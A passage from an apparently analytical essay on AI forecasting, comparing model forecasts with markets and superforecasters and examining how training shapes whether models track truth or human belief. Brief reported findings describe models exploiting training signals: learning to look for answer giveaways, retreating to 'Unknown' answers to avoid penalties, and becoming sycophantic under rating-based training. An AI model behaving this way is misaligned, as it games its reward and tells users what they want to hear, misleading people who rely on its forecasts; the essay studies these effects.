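| 1,610 forecasts on 322 actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |

Adding the price didn't seem to improve the system's forecasts on the ForecastBench questions, but those forecasts may already have included the price's information. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.075, for a version of the system that had the price in its prompt, and 0.085 for one that didn't. Some of the questions also have resolution dates as late as 2050, and the superforecasters' score on this set, 0.074, matches the one in Karger and colleagues' original results, where they scored open questions against later crowd forecasts. The system may therefore have earned part of its score by predicting human belief.

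The actively traded markets are a harder test. The system did worse than the market price, but combining the two improved on the price's score by about 0.005, which is evidence that a model can add information without being the better forecaster. The 95% interval for the system's weight in the combination runs from 0.12 to 0.47. Each market supplied five forecasts that share one outcome, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts.

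The improvement might not come entirely from the model's own information, because Alur and colleagues didn't recalibrate the price first. If prices were too extreme, mixing them with a constant forecast of 50% would also have improved the score. Leaked outcomes could have helped too, since this was a backtest. When they used a different language model, 17% of its news searches leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. That model scored 0.108, apparently beating the market. They estimate that leaks were much rarer in their main system, and that removing suspect results barely changed its score on ForecastBench. They don't report the same check for the actively traded markets.

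A live test avoided leaks but was too small to settle the question. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be luck. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that no claim of parity with superforecasters has yet ruled out both leakage and noise, but calls the report on this system the most careful attempt.

### Weak models that improve a crowd forecast

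A model can improve a better forecast if its disagreements point in the right direction. Let g be the crowd forecast, f the model's forecast and Y the outcome. Write d = f − g for the disagreement and e = g − Y for the crowd's error. Moving the crowd forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the model changes its expected Brier score to

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²].

The best λ is −E[de]/E[d²], which lowers the score by E[de]²/E[d²]. If the disagreements are unrelated to the crowd's errors, E[de] is zero and including the model's forecasts can't improve the score, however often the model disagrees. If the model tends to be higher when the crowd is too low, including its forecasts can improve the score even if they are much worse than the crowd's.

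*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested whether four open models could improve on outside forecasts for 4,974 resolved questions. The outside forecast for each question came from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The models couldn't search and didn't see that forecast. The best model scored 0.0946, where lower is better, and the outside forecasts scored 0.0757 after recalibration. Combining all four models with the outside forecasts improved the score to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

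The gain depended on where the outside forecast came from. It was 0.0048 on the forecasting platform INFER and 0.0037 on the prediction market Manifold, but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the true gain may be zero. For events priced at 50%, a gain of 0.0004 is about what a model would get by separating them into groups with 52% and 48% chances, which is close to the result for models in the Vaticinus analysis. The two studies therefore seem consistent for one large market, although most prices are not near 50% and the conversion is rough.

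The models also contributed less when more people had taken part. Tiwari and colleagues divided the market and crowd questions into four groups by trading volume or number of forecasters. The combined weight on the models fell from 0.20 in the group with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the group with the most. We would expect this if large crowds had already used most of the information the models had. The models may have supplied common knowledge that a handful of forecasters had overlooked, in which case the gain is little evidence of whether they track truth beyond what people believe.

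These were retrospective forecasts, so the models could have remembered some outcomes, although their stated cutoffs were at least 31 days before the forecast dates. Memory would probably help most with famous events, which tend to attract the most traders. The pattern across groups is therefore weak evidence against memory. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the 95% interval included zero.

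Showing a model the outside forecast roughly halved the information it could add, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. In the matched ForecastBench runs, however, Vaticinus Research found that showing models the price barely changed the information they added, which was 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it. Those models added so little without the price that seeing it could hardly reduce the amount. To get a model's own information, it is better to ask for its forecast before showing it the crowd's, since the two can be combined later.

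Better models may also add less to a combined forecast, because their forecasts correlate more with the human consensus. This is how Vaticinus Research summarises what Jeddi, Segovia-Martín and Servan-Schreiber (2026) call the accuracy–correlation effect in *Crowdsourced versus Large Language Models Forecasting*.

Higher correlation with the crowd wouldn't by itself make better models add less to its forecast. In the earlier example, the crowd's errors add 0.010 to its expected Brier score. Combining its forecast optimally with that of the model whose errors are 20 points reduces this to 0.008. Using the better model, whose errors are 10 points, reduces it to 0.005, even though that model's forecasts are more correlated with the crowd's. If better models add less, their *errors* must be getting more like the crowd's. That could happen because they imitate people more closely, or because they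 now have access to the same news and lack the same facts.

### Interest-rate decisions

The *Financial Times* test on US interest rates shows how an AI system can match a market partly by reading its prices. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote in explaining its April 2026 forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, it named Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices as its starting points. A tie with the market is therefore close to the result that copying would produce, even though nobody put a price in the prompt.

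The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong. That may be true, but interest-rate decisions offer few chances to show such judgement. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which the prediction market Kalshi's central forecasts matched every Federal Reserve decision in the period. Other forecasters were wrong only once, when the Fed cut rates by half a point in September 2024.

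When the favourite nearly always wins, forecasters can differ only in how confident they are. If the market assigned a 92% probability to the right decision all 14 times, even a perfect forecaster would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3 against it. A system with excellent judgement could easily have tied with the market in this test.

Superforecasters have a longer record on these decisions. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the *Financial Times* found them 30% more accurate than futures markets on average in 2024–2025. This result doesn't conflict with Kalshi's, because futures markets are different from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that the company's superforecasters also did better than Polymarket on 25 central bank decisions. Good Judgment, unlike the newspaper, has a commercial interest in that comparison.

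Cases where the market is badly wrong would be more revealing. Good Judgment says that after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung strongly towards no further rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. A model that simulates human belief would have moved with the market. The AI test started too late to include this episode.

### What trading profits would show

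Trading profits are closely related to added information. Suppose an event has a market price of 70%, so a "yes" contract that pays $1 costs 70 cents and a "no" contract costs 30 cents. A trader with $100 thinks the chance is 85% and spends $85 on "yes" and $15 on "no". If the event happens, the trader ends up with $85/0.70, or about $121. If it doesn't, the trader ends up with $15/0.30, or $50.

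Depending on the outcome, the bet multiplies the trader's money by 0.85/0.70 or 0.15/0.30, the same ratios as in the likelihood-ratio calculation for these two forecasts. If the trader keeps betting this way, final wealth divided by starting wealth equals the likelihood ratio between the trader's probabilities and the market's, ignoring fees.

The founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and prediction markets by similar margins. Astral Codex Ten believes both claims but publishes no account records, so outsiders can't check the size of the profits or how the systems made them.

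If the Kalshi claim is accurate and nobody added more money, luck is a poor explanation for the gain. When prices are fair, any betting strategy has at most a 1 in K chance of multiplying its money by K, and here K is about 57,000. Even if 1,000 traders had tried, the chance that any of them would have done this well by luck is less than 2%.

The prices must then have been wrong in ways the system could exploit, but exploiting such errors doesn't require better judgement than people have. Astral Codex Ten points out that many people can beat prediction markets, but they need hours to find each mispriced contract and can put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrects. An AI system can search hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits.

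A human-belief simulator could even make money without predicting events well. If it guessed how other traders would react to a news story, it could buy before they did and sell to them afterwards. Its profit would then depend on their beliefs rather than on the outcome. A useful trading record would therefore list every deposit and trade, and separate contracts sold early from those held until the question resolved. It would also give the time of each trade, because a system that reads a court's ruling a minute before other traders can beat the market price just by repeating what the judge wrote.

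## Whether a model could win by combining human beliefs

A model could forecast better than everyone whose writing it learned from, even if it had no information that people lack. People make different mistakes, and combining their beliefs cancels many of them out. A human-belief simulator might therefore win a forecasting contest by combining the beliefs of the people it simulates.

Suppose 25 judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least 13 judges are, and the probability of that is

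Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), summed from k = 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85.

A model that always gave the majority's answer would be right 85% of the time, far more often than any single judge, even though it would only be reporting what the judges believed.

The gain depends on the judges making separate mistakes. People who read the same news or hold the same misconception tend to be wrong together, and voting doesn't help on a question that most of them get wrong. In each row of this table, a single judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but some rows include misleading questions, which most judges get wrong.

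| Questions | Majority of 25 judges | Majority of very many judges |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions; judges right 60% of the time on each | 85% | 100% |
| 20% misleading (judges right 20% of the time), the rest ordinary (70%) | 79% | 80% |
| 40% misleading (judges right 30% of the time), the rest ordinary (80%) | 61% | 60% |

In the last row, voting gains almost nothing, and adding more judges makes the result slightly worse.

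The same is true of probabilities. If n forecasts have errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two forecasts have correlation ρ, the errors add

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

to the expected Brier score of their average. In the earlier example of superforecasters with independent errors of 15 percentage points, the loss shrank towards zero as n grew. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 forecasts only reduces it from 0.0225 to 0.0117, and no number of extra forecasters can reduce it below 0.0112.

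### The null hypothesis the test needs

A majority vote is often not the best way to combine people's beliefs. In the last row of the table, about 20 of the 25 judges agree on an ordinary question, and they are right. On a misleading question, 17 or 18 usually agree, and they are wrong. Someone who had learned this pattern from earlier questions would side with the majority when at least 19 judges agreed, and with the minority otherwise. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, this rule, which uses only the judges' votes, is right about 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the majority and 60% for a single judge.

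A null hypothesis is the explanation that the data have to rule out. If researchers want to show that a model knows more than people's beliefs could tell it, the null can't be that the model copies a typical person, such as one of the labelers who rate its answers. It can't be that the model copies the majority either. The null has to be that the model reports

P(Y = 1 | B₁, …, Bₙ),

the best estimate anyone could make from the beliefs B₁ to Bₙ of all the people concerned.

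To test this, researchers need the individual forecasts. They could fit several ways of combining them on one set of resolved questions, then check on another set whether the model improves on the best combination. The Vaticinus analysis uses a test of added information that is easier to pass, because it compares the model with a single market price. A model could add information to that price just by giving more weight to the more reliable traders.

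A model that computed the best combination of people's beliefs would fall between the two hypotheses the test is meant to separate. It would estimate what is true, but with those beliefs as its only evidence. If everyone was wrong and nothing in the pattern of their beliefs revealed the error, the model would be wrong too.

### Imitators that outplay their teachers

Imitation can produce this kind of voting without anyone designing it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on transcripts of human chess games from the website Lichess. The games came only from players rated up to 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The models learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

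A language model gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how it uses these probabilities. At temperature 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts players would make it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at this setting can't beat the best player it learned from, because its average result is the average of the players' results. Close to temperature 0, the model almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

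At low temperature, the models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player of that strength would take more than 90% of the points against one rated 1,000. For the model limited to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and blunder at different moments, so a vote among them removes the blunders.

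The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were not varied enough, and found that their moves varied less in common positions. This explanation is plausible, but less variety could also mean that stronger players make fewer mistakes, which would leave less for a vote to correct. Under either explanation, imitating superforecasters should produce a smaller gain than imitating novices.

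Zhang and colleagues stress that they found only the removal of errors, and no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists removing errors as one of three ways an imitator can surpass its sources. It tests these with invented facts about fictional people and places, which a model could learn only from simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Only about 20 of the 100 experts gave the correct answer to a given question, but it was still the most common answer because the others' mistakes were scattered over many different answers.

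Abreu and colleagues concede that people's errors are rarely independent, because non-experts often share misconceptions. Their second route doesn't need errors to be independent. If lawyers write more about law than other people do, a model trained on everyone's writing will learn about law mostly from lawyers. It can then outperform most people on legal questions even if they share a mistake.

The third route is to combine facts when no single person knows all of them. For example, one expert might know who directs a company and another might know where that director was born. A model that learned from both could name the birthplace of the company's director, even if nobody had believed that answer before.

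This third route matters most for forecasting. A chess model can learn from many players who faced similar positions, but a language model's training text may contain no forecasts of an event after its cutoff. If so, the model has to combine what people wrote about related matters, and it is hard to say how combining human beliefs in this way differs from working out what is likely to happen.

### A crowd of models

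Researchers can also combine forecasts from several models. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) asked twelve models for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Each model answered each question three times within 48 hours of its opening, and the study took the median of all the answers. Because the test was live, outcomes could not leak into the forecasts. The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the human crowd, from a tournament with 925 forecasters.

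The twelve models' individual scores averaged about 0.23, so combining their forecasts helped. But GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both crowds, though with only 31 questions that score might have been luck. The gap between the two crowds had a standard error of about 0.04, so their near-tie is weak evidence that they were equally good.

The models also shared a bias that combining them couldn't remove. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events, or 45%, happened. Most of the models leaned towards "yes", so their median did too.

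In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast and invited them to revise their own. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Simply averaging each model's first forecast with the crowd's median would have scored significantly better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. So these models, now long out of date, combined beliefs less well than averaging did.

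Newer bots may share errors too. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus found that a team of the two best bots did about as well as teams of up to ten, perhaps because the bots were so similar. Of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey, nine said they used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. According to Metaculus, some developers now include a model in their systems mainly because its errors differ from those of the other models.

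### A prompt tuned to agree with the crowd

If a model's skill came only from simulating the crowd, making it a better simulator should also make it a better forecaster, at least while the crowd forecasts better than the model. In an experiment at Metaculus that comes close to testing this, Wilson used a program to search for prompts that would improve a model's forecasts. The program tried 25 prompts, had another model alter and combine the five best, and repeated this until it had tested 100 prompts.

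To avoid waiting for outcomes, Wilson scored each forecast as if the community forecast were the true probability. If the community says c and the model says p, the score is

100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)].

This is highest when p equals c, so it penalises a model for being better than the crowd, as Wilson acknowledges. ForecastBench's early scoring of open questions does the same.

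The best prompt raised GPT-4.1's score from 15.0 to 21.5 on 230 questions that the search had not used. Repeating the community forecast would have scored 38.8, so the model could have improved much more by agreeing with people more. But Metaculus reports that the tuned prompt scored lower than the original in the fall 2025 live tournament, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71, over about 350 questions each.

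Metaculus lists several possible explanations but has not tested them:

- The community forecasts may have been out of date when Wilson used them.
- Matching people's opinions may differ from predicting facts.
- Wilson tuned the prompts on single forecasts, while Metaculus' bots normally combine several.
- The tuning questions may not have resembled those in the tournament.

The tuned prompt may have led GPT-4.1 to make the same errors as the crowd, or to imitate the crowd on questions where it had better reasons for a different forecast. It may also have worked only on the kind of question in the tuning set. Or the difference of 1.95 points could be luck. If the gap between the two prompts' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 18 points, as the gap between bots and professionals did in spring 2026, 1.95 would be about twice its standard error. With a standard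 deviation of 42 points, as in 2025, it would be less than one standard error.

Agreement with the crowd still helps identify large differences in skill. Wilson checked that the same score ranked three models in the order they had finished in an earlier tournament, which Metaculus had scored on real outcomes. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that simulating the crowd more closely always improves forecasts, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1's skill came from another source.

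### Questions on which nobody has forecast

ForecastBench's dataset questions have no crowd forecast for a model to draw on, and many AI systems now appear to beat superforecasters on them. The Forecasting Research Institute offers the modest explanation that these questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates (how often similar things have happened before), and language models are well suited to both.

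A forecaster can do well with simple arithmetic. Suppose the question is whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month. If such records last four years on average, the chance of losing one in a month is about 1 in 48, so a good forecast is 98%. A more cautious forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score about 0.006 worse. Or suppose a share's yearly return averages 8% with a standard deviation of 25%. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance that the price will be higher in 30 days is about 54%, and most forecasters will struggle to improve on that.

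A system that applied such formulas to hundreds of questions could beat experts who had less time or patience. That would be a real forecasting skill, but it would not show whether the model tracks truth or human belief. Nobody had an opinion on the exact question for the model to copy, but textbooks and articles explain these methods at length. A model that simulated a careful statistician would do the same arithmetic and give the same answer as a model that tracked the truth.

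Better evidence would come from questions where there is reason to depart from the formula. For the swimming record, one reason might be that the world championships fall within the month. Researchers could give a fixed formula the same data as the model, record both forecasts, and, before the outcomes are known, select the questions on which the two differ most. If the model's forecasts were more accurate than the formula's on those questions, base rates and trends could not explain all of its skill. Beating superforecasters can't show this, because they may not have used the formula.

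### Predicting which research idea will work

The result of a new experiment doesn't exist until somebody runs it, and usually no crowd has forecast it. But researchers have mostly tested models on experiments that were already published, and the way people write up an experiment can reveal its result.

In 2024, Luo and colleagues reported that language models surpassed human experts at predicting neuroscience results in a test called BrainBench. According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), the model sees the original abstract of a published paper and a version in which a language model has changed the results but not the background or methods. Wen and colleagues consider the test easy because even a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters gets more than 80% right.

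Patterns in human writing could explain much of that success. Scientists write the background of an abstract after they know the results, and they choose background that leads up to those results. A model that judges coherence well could pick the original abstract without being able to predict the experiment's result from its design.

Wen and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model read summaries of two ideas for improving AI systems, with the results removed, and had to say which had worked better on a set of standard tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from before its training cutoff and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was published later. The system could search only for papers from before the cutoff. Its accuracy was 77%, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

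The paper understates the 52% result by describing it as no better than random guessing. The model was asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and was counted as wrong if its answers conflicted. A model that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs. A model without any insight would reach about 50% only if its preferences were consistent across both orders but unrelated to which idea worked.

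The comparison with people used 45 pairs on language-model research. The majority of five experts was right on 22 of them and the system on 29. If the experts and the system made their mistakes independently, luck would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The experts' result also shows that voting may gain little. Individual experts agreed with their majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if they had all flipped coins. They seem to have shared a few beliefs, but these didn't help them predict the results.

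Wen and colleagues tested whether features of the writing gave away the better idea. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system, and its accuracy didn't depend on which idea was newer. They also tested 289 other features, such as being more specialised, chosen from a language model's suggestions. On average, the system was right on 81% of pairs when the feature pointed to the better idea and 69% when it pointed to the worse one. Such features may therefore explain some of its success, but probably not most of it.

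The cleanest check used 33 pairs involving ideas that researchers had tested but never published, so the system could not have memorised the results. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of skill on unpublished work.

In a follow-up study, a much smaller model got similar accuracy. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It was right on 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But they split the ideas at random within each period instead of by date, so the model trained on rivals of the test ideas from the same leaderboards and years. It could have learned which kinds of method tended to win on each leaderboard.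 Mule and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to leaderboards in other fields with results published since 2024, which is harder to explain this way.

In both studies, the models learned from published results, which are different from published opinions. A model might learn a regularity across thousands of result tables that no researcher has noticed, and so predict better than any combination of researchers' beliefs about the two ideas. That would rule out the null hypothesis if "human beliefs" means beliefs about the question itself, but the model could still be the stronger simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, which reasons as well as possible from everything people have recorded.

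### Experiments run after the forecast was possible

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. They ran each changed program and measured its new score. Five models then predicted the new scores from the old code, the proposed change and the old score. Because the experiments were new, their results were not in any model's training text.

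The table covers the 269 usable changes. R² is the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the average actual change per unit of change the model predicted.

| Model | R² | Right about the direction | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
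| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

When the models predicted a change, the actual change was on average smaller (last column), so if anything their predictions were too extreme. Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that all the models underestimate the effects of changes, because the largest actual changes were larger than the models predicted. But a forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme values than those that occur, just as a forecaster who is unsure whether an event will happen should say 70% and not 100%.

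Memory of the outcomes can't explain these results, but general patterns in human writing might. One change added a second model to the program and averaged the two models' predictions, which lowered the program's error from 0.432 to 0.361. Data scientists have long recommended averaging models, and all eight competitions are public. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. They wanted plausible proposals rather than sabotage, but a model may sometimes have recognised that a change was meant to hurt the score and guessed its effect from that.

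Some of the skill seems to come from working through the details. When Opus 5.5 reasoned for longer, its R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49, and the three strongest models did worse when they couldn't see the changed code, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. No people made predictions, so the study can't show whether the models did better than a good combination of data scientists' beliefs would have.

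*TasteVal* (2026) reports a similar test on 1,173 experiments that also gave models the scores of earlier experiments in the same series. The simplest strategy is to predict that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed half the gap between that strategy and the best result that random variation allows. As with the database questions, a tougher comparison would be a formula that used all the earlier scores.

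Models have done much worse in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), they predicted the outcomes of experiments with 14% to 26% accuracy, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A model that was good at either simulating the experts' beliefs or tracking the truth would have been more accurate when it was more confident, so these models did neither well.

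### When the outcome is what people think

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show different groups different texts and compare their answers. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 how various Americans would answer after reading each text, and calculated the predicted effects from these simulated answers. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters.

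GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies were published, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. A correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size, and Bansal and colleagues note that models tend to overestimate effects in social science. In an earlier test, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched a group of 119 experts in predicting the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender (*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*).

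These experiments are a poor test of whether a model tracks truth or human belief, because the outcome is what people believe or say. A model that perfectly simulated human belief would predict the survey answers perfectly. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes language models as systems trained to mimic certain kinds of human behaviour in text, and survey answers are one of those kinds.

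The results help distinguish a model that simulates the forecasters from one that simulates the participants. The first would report what the forecasters expected the experiment to show, including their mistakes about other people. The second could do better than the forecasters, as GPT-4 may have done, even if it couldn't predict events that don't depend on what people think.

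## What different kinds of training reward

A model may learn to simulate people or to estimate what will happen, depending partly on what its training rewards. Most models learn first by predicting the next word and then from human ratings. Researchers have also trained some models on the outcomes of real events.

### Predicting the next word

In next-word prediction, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This is the logarithmic score again, so a model does best by giving every continuation its true probability.

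Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can require more intelligence than its writers had. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply two primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, if a news report begins "The court ruled on Tuesday that the law was", the reporter already knew the ruling. Perfectly imitating the reporter's style and opinions wouldn't supply the next word, so the model has to estimate how the court ruled. Burns's thought experiment about future newspapers is based on this idea.

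One reader objected that the title makes a claim about the models, while the argument is only about the task they train on. A model can respond to a demanding task by getting good at the easy parts. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* goes further and argues that because human-like processes produce the text, even an extremely capable model will simulate only human content, nothing superhuman. That seems too strong, since a court's ruling also shapes the text, and a model that predicts the ruling will predict the text better. I think the better objection is that this improvement is small.

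To see how small, split the model's loss on a news report into two parts:

loss = −ln P(outcome) − ln P(wording | outcome).

Suppose the report has 500 words and the model's loss averages 2 nats per word, or 1,000 nats in total. If the court had an 85% chance of upholding the law and the model gave that outcome 70%, correcting the forecast would reduce the loss by 0.061 nats on average, about one part in 16,000. Nearly all the rest of the loss comes from predicting how people write, whom they quote and what they think. Training covers so much text that tiny reductions can still add up, but a model with limited capacity may lower its loss more by using that capacity to predict things other than court rulings.

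The model can also often recall an outcome instead of forecasting it. Its training text usually includes many reports of the same ruling, in no particular order, so after training on one report, it can predict the outcome in the others from memory.

Some training text rewards a model for simulating human belief. When someone writes on a forum "I'd put the chance at", the next word depends on what that person believes, so the model does best by predicting the belief, even if the belief is wrong. A researcher's request for a probability looks more like this forum post than like a news report. Next-word prediction could therefore give a model good knowledge of the world and still teach it to answer forecasting questions as a person would.

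### Ratings from people who don't know the outcome

Raters who judge a forecast before the event can reward only what seems plausible to them. Suppose a rater believes the event has a chance h and penalises a forecast p by (p − h)². Averaged over many raters, the penalty is

(p − h̄)² + Var(h),

where h̄ is the raters' average belief and Var(h) is the variance of their beliefs. The model controls only the first term, so its best forecast is h̄, which is what a human-belief simulator reports. If the raters average 70% and the evidence supports 85%, training penalises the better forecast.

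Real raters also read the model's reasons and may change their minds. A good argument could move them from 70% to 85%, so their ratings would reward the better forecast. But a persuasive bad argument could be rewarded in the same way, and the raters can't check either argument against the outcome.

There is some evidence that this kind of training makes models worse at judging their own uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-word prediction, but that later training on instructions and human ratings hurts their calibration even when it improves accuracy. This later training can also make models more sycophantic, so that they adjust their confidence to agree with the user. One possible mechanism, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*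 (2026), is that the reward model, a second model that developers usually train to predict the human ratings, often gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct.

It is less clear that the ratings themselves cause the damage. Developers usually train a model on example answers to instructions before they use ratings. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured calibration after each stage and found that training on the examples damaged it significantly, while training on the ratings did little further harm. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 before and after both stages and found that the later version's answers depended more on how the researchers phrased the question. That comparison can't show which stage caused the change.

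These results concern questions with known answers and may not apply to forecasts, where Alur and colleagues found hedging instead of overconfidence. Raters may prefer a firm tone on factual questions and a cautious probability on uncertain ones, but this is a guess.

### How outcome-based training works

In outcome-based training, nobody has to judge whether a forecast is plausible. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the process in detail in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, where they use it to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

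One language model read 248,321 dated news articles and wrote up to three forecasting questions about each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected about 60% of these questions, usually because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and kept the best remaining question from each article. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers, so the second model rewrote or discarded them. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained. Training on the unfiltered questions made the forecasting model worse, probably because it learned to look for giveaways.

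Next, Chandak and colleagues restricted the model's evidence for each question to at most five passages from a frozen news archive, all published at least a month before the question resolved. The model then wrote eight separate answers, each with its own reasoning, a best guess and a probability q that the guess was right.

To score an answer, another model compared the guess with what had happened. A correct guess earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one lost q². If the guess has a true chance c of being right, its expected score is

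c × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − c) × q² = 2cq − q²,

which is highest, at c², when q = c. So the model does best by reporting its honest confidence. But a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns at most 0.0025 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. Models trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a correct guess, which raises the expected reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

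Rewarding only correct guesses didn't work either. The model's confidence became so unreliable that it scored worse than if it had always reported zero confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this kind of reward gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model was confident or cautious. Training on correct labels doesn't produce accurate probabilities unless the score also rewards that accuracy.

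The last step is to update the model. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. It then makes the reasoning behind better-than-average answers more likely, and the rest less likely. Suppose the question is a yes-or-no one with a true chance of 80%, and the model's answers are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, the updates push towards or away from each forecast as follows:

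| Forecast | Push if the event happens | Push if it doesn't | Average push | Average push after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 | +0.42 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | +0.64 |

Training on a single event pushes the model towards 90% if the event happens and towards 60% if it doesn't. Training favours the correct 80% only on average, over many similar questions.

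The last column shows the effect of dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group, as the original version of GRPO does. Here the rewards vary less when the event happens, so the division magnifies the updates from those cases more, and training favours 90%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division can distort forecasts for questions with any number of possible outcomes. In the paper's experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. Chandak and colleagues leave the division out.

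### What the trained models gained

Chandak and colleagues tested their model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, after the original model's release. Their model scored better than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model 15 times its size. But gpt-oss-120b did significantly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

Mantic, a forecasting company, used outcome-based training on gpt-oss-120b and described the results in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. The table compares them with results from Ye and colleagues and from *Future-as-Label* by Turtel and colleagues.

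| Work | Original model | Training questions | Score before | Score after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
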